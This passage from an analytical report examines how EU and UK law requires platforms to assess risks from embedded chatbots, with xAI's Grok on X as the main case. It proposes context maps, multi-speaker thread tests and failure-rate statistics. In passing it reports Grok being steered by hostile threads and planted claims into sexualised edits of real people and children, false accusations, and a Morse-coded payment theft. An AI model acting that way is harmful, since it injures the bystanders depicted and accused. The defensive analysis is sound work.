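Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A company that wrote a frank assessment but launched the feature unchanged could satisfy Article 34 and still breach Article 35.

The Act does not define "critical impact". Letting a public bot alter strangers' photographs seems a clear example. Changing a few lines of a prompt does not look like one, but the lines that xAI's software restored in July 2025 did more damage than most new features do.

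Section 9 of Britain's Online Safety Act appears to set a lower threshold. Before making any *significant change* to a service's design or operation, the provider must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reported that Ofcom was checking whether X had made this assessment. Platforms had to finish their first assessments by 16 March 2025, and Grok was already replying in public by then, so X's first assessment should have covered it.

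The British duty is narrower in another respect, because it covers only "illegal content", which the Act defines as content that amounts to a criminal offence. Most of Grok's wrong answers about breaking news would not qualify. The European duty also covers harm to public debate.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the model's supplier. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Article 55 applies to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk if their training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their providers must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the models, including with simulated attacks.

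According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, a model embedded in a very large platform is subject to the Digital Services Act's risk rules, and the matching duties in the AI Act are presumed to be met unless significant new risks emerge. That presumption is sensible only if the platform assesses the model.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban includes systems designed for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Records of thorough testing would help a company defend its safeguards. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban or should have enforced its existing rules. The ban is clearer than Article 34 but covers only these images, while Article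 34 can reach harms that lawmakers did not think to list.

### When the platform and the model have different owners

X and xAI have belonged to the same group since xAI bought X in March 2025, but regulators have to deal with them separately. Ofcom's case is against the company that provides X. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this matter. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots. The Act can therefore cover an image that Grok posts on X but not the same image if somebody makes it in Grok's own app without sharing it.

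Vergnolle argues that this division should not have kept Grok out of X's European assessments. She examines how the companies and their software fit together and concludes that Grok on X is either part of X's service or a related system, both of which Article 34 covers. The Commission has not yet ruled on this, but her reading fits the text well, since Grok's account publishes on X and answers X's users.

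A platform that rents its model from an unrelated company still has to assess the feature, because the legal duty belongs to the service where people encounter the feature. A contract can make the supplier pay for a failure, but it cannot transfer that duty. The platform also needs the supplier's test results and a promise of notice before the model changes. Without notice, an update could make the assessment obsolete without the platform's staff knowing.

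A risk assessment ought to be easier when one company owns both the platform and the model, because the platform's staff can ask colleagues for the system prompt, the logs and the results. The company also cannot use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not having them.

Sometimes a third company gets involved uninvited, as Bankr did when it attached a wallet to Grok's account. X could have recorded that other companies' bots read Grok's replies and act on them, and asked what the worst consequence might be, even though it could hardly have predicted the theft in detail.

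### What X and Meta have told regulators

X has produced three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". The sections on protecting children dealt mainly with age checks and which parts of the site minors could reach, and much less with what other people might do with a child's picture.

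X's yearly reports may have come too early to cover image editing, which could excuse that omission, but Grok had been answering in public threads since March 2025. The law also requires a separate assessment before an important function goes live. If X made one for image editing, it has not published it.

xAI's model cards cannot take its place, because they report laboratory tests of a model and not of the bot on X.

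The European Commission has criticised Meta's reports for a different fault, covering a risk but analysing it badly. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) concerns scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's provisional view is that Meta did not properly assess how severe or probable the scams were, or study the tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as faked endorsements by public figures. It adds that the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual reports and that Meta did not learn from experience. In another case, the Commission called Meta's risk assessment concerning children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

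Neither case concerns Meta AI. The test of its public replies on Threads excludes the EU and the United Kingdom, so neither the European nor the British duty required Meta to assess the test before starting it.

The European Commission has reached a final decision against the online marketplace Temu. Its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Temu also failed to consider how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. By that standard, a summary of research on chatbots in general would be an inadequate assessment of Grok, and X would have to test Grok on its own platform.

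### A map of what the model reads and can do

A useful assessment starts with a list of everything that can enter the model's context. Engineers should compile it from the text the software sends to the model, because design documents can be out of date. In July 2025, for example, xAI's model received retired instructions that nobody at the company had intended to include.

| What the model reads | Who controls it | What to test |
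|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Company staff | Whether the text sent matches the text that staff approved |
| Earlier posts in the thread | Anyone who can reply | Hostile, mistaken and copied posts |
| Photographs | Any user, including pictures of other people | Requests to alter or identify a real person |
| Names and biographies | The account's owner | Abuse or accusations that the model might read out |
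| Advertisement fields | Advertisers | Links that X forbids in the main text |
| Retrieved posts and pages | Anyone who can publish online | A false claim with no reliable account beside it |
| The bot's earlier replies | The bot, often at a user's request | Whether one bad answer leads to another |

The second half of the map covers what the model can do, such as publish text, edit a picture, call a payment bot or open a mailbox. For each action, the assessment should record whose permission the software checks. Users who asked Grok to edit photographs had permission to use it, but nobody had asked the people in the photographs. The assessment should also re-examine previously harmless inputs whenever the model gains a new ability. A photograph carries little risk when a bot can only describe it, but much more once the bot can publish an altered copy.

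### Tests in realistic threads

Most tests of chatbots use one person and one question. A platform also needs threads with several speakers. Testers can put the same question under a friendly thread, a hostile one and one full of mistakes, while leaving everything else unchanged. If $F_h$ is the share of bad answers in the hostile version and $F_n$ the share in the neutral one, then

$$F_h - F_n$$

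estimates how much the hostile posts contributed. Such a test could show before launch that an instruction to match the thread's tone was dangerous.

The assessment must test planted claims separately, in simulations like those used to test research agents. Testers should record the exposure rate and the conditional mention rate separately, because a high exposure rate suggests a problem with the search, while a high conditional mention rate suggests a problem with the model. Some tests should include no reliable source, as in the first hour after an attack, to check whether the bot says that it doesn't know.

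Native speakers of languages other than English should write some of the tests, starting with the languages in which the bot is most active and those where the company has few moderators. Tests translated from English would miss much of what matters, because hateful codes, politicians' nicknames and local rumours differ from country to country, and "every damn time" has no obvious equivalent in Polish.

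The company cannot repeat a full study after every prompt edit, but it can keep a fixed set of several thousand conversations and run them through the complete system after each change to the prompt, the search, the filters or the code that connects them. A new capability, a new audience or a bad result would trigger a full assessment. This is stricter than the law, which covers only critical or significant changes.

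### People who never used the bot

Many of the people harmed in these cases had not asked Grok anything, including the children in the photographs and Ahmed al-Ahmed, the bystander at Bondi Beach. A product team naturally thinks about its users and can overlook these people. The preamble to the Digital Services Act advises platforms to check their assumptions with the groups that a risk affects most. For image editing, that would have meant talking to past victims of faked nude pictures, who could have told X which requests to expect.

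The Online Safety Act requires platforms to take complaints from *affected persons*, who include people who don't use the service but are the subject of its content. For example, if Ana had no account on X and learned from a neighbour that Grok had called her a thief, she should be able to complain without joining. The assessment should test this by having someone without an account report a harmful reply and timing how long the platform takes to remove it.

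### Deciding when to stop a launch

The company should write down its limits before it sees any test results, because a team that has worked on a feature for months will be tempted to accept a bad result. It should also name someone who can stop the launch and does not report to the product team. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to test a feature used by millions, and would find it even harder to stop a launch.

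A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives, for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean tests support a claim that the rate is below about 0.1%. The table applies this to a bot that writes 10 million replies a day.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that limit |
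|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 10 |

A few thousand tests may be enough for swearing, but even three million tests without a failure could not rule out ten sexual images of children a day, which would be intolerable. The sensible decision for that risk is to withhold the capability, for example by not letting a public bot edit photographs of real people at all.

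After launch, the company has to check the assessment's predictions against actual use. If it expected a hundred requests a day to undress somebody and receives ten thousand, it should suspend the feature and reassess it. Reading random replies is a slow way to find failures. If 0.09% of replies fail, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 40% chance of finding none of the failures. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on replies that are spreading fast, that users have reported or that name a private person.

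### Nine thousand bad replies a day

Suppose that the bot fails in 0.09% of its 10 million daily replies, the rate at which an automated filter flagged Grok's surviving replies from 2025. Then

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0009 = 9{,}000$$

replies a day are bad, or about one every ten seconds. The company could truthfully advertise that 99.91% of its answers pass.

Whether 9,000 bad replies a day is too many depends partly on how many people see them. At 40 views each, close to the median for Grok, they would get 360,000 views a day. If one of them went viral and reached two million views, it would account for about 85% of the views of all 9,000. A platform that can't prevent every bad reply could therefore still prevent much of the harm by checking replies in large threads more carefully than the rest.

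Severity matters even more. The harm from a reply might be written as

$$\text{harm} = a + b\,v$$

where $v$ is the number of views, $b$ is the harm that each view adds, and $a$ is the harm that the reply does however few people see it. For a needless swear word, both $a$ and $b$ are close to zero. For a false accusation, most of the harm comes from $b$, since it grows as neighbours and employers read it. For a sexual image of a child, $a$ is enormous. The estimate of 23,000 such images in eleven days works out at about 2,100 a day. That is less than a quarter of the 9,000 in the example and far worse than 9,000 rude jokes.

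The rate is also not a fixed property of the model. If $q$ is the share of requests that seek a particular harm and $c$ is the share of those that the model grants, the failure rate is

$$f = q \times c$$

Let $q$ be the share of all requests that ask the bot to undress somebody in a picture, and $c$ the share of those that the model grants. Suppose the bot receives 10 million requests a day and $c$ is 80%. If $q$ is one in 10,000, the bot publishes 800 such pictures a day. On a public platform, everyone in the thread can see that a request worked and copy it. If $q$ rises to one in 100 as a result, the bot publishes 80,000 a day, although the model has not changed. A company should therefore set its limit on $c$, which it can measure before launch, and not rely on $q$ staying low.

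### Cost, delay and the limits of foresight

Running the tests is the cheapest part of an assessment. For a bot that posts 10 million replies a day, 100,000 test replies need about as much computing as fourteen minutes of normal service. Having people review the results costs more. Reading 5,000 of them at a minute each would take two people about a week, and using native speakers in twenty languages would multiply that. A company of X's size can afford this but a small forum could not, which is a good reason to expect less of the forum, or to expect it to buy a bot that somebody else has tested in comparable conditions.

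Delay is a more serious objection, because Grok's correct answers are useful too, and a rule that slowed every change would also slow repairs. In July 2025, xAI needed to remove a bad instruction at once. Companies can let staff withdraw a feature or instruction immediately and test the result afterwards, but require tests before any change that adds a capability or loosens a restriction. Delaying image editing by a month would have done X's users very little harm.

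Waiting for regulators to act after the harm is slower still. The Commission and Ofcom each spent more than ten months on Grok without reaching a decision. Ofcom must go through the courts to use its strongest measures, such as having a site blocked. Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, conceded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action" (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim steps itself.

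A risk assessment can identify useful safeguards without predicting the specific tricks people will use. Probably no assessor would have predicted a payment order in Morse code, or a meme that taught Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". But strangers could influence Grok's replies, and another program might make payments based on them. Those two facts were enough to justify a spending limit. Assessments will still miss some problems, because tests can only include the threads that somebody thought of, and a model may behave differently once millions of people are trying to provoke it.

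A company can also complete an assessment without seriously looking for risks. The Digital Services Act requires an annual independent audit as well as the platform's own report, yet X still produced three reports that left out Grok. If the Commission rules that platforms must include embedded models in their assessments, that omission will at least be harder to repeat. Publishing the test conversations along with the results would let outsiders rerun them and see what the company had failed to try. Some conversations would have to stay private because they would show people how to produce the same harm.
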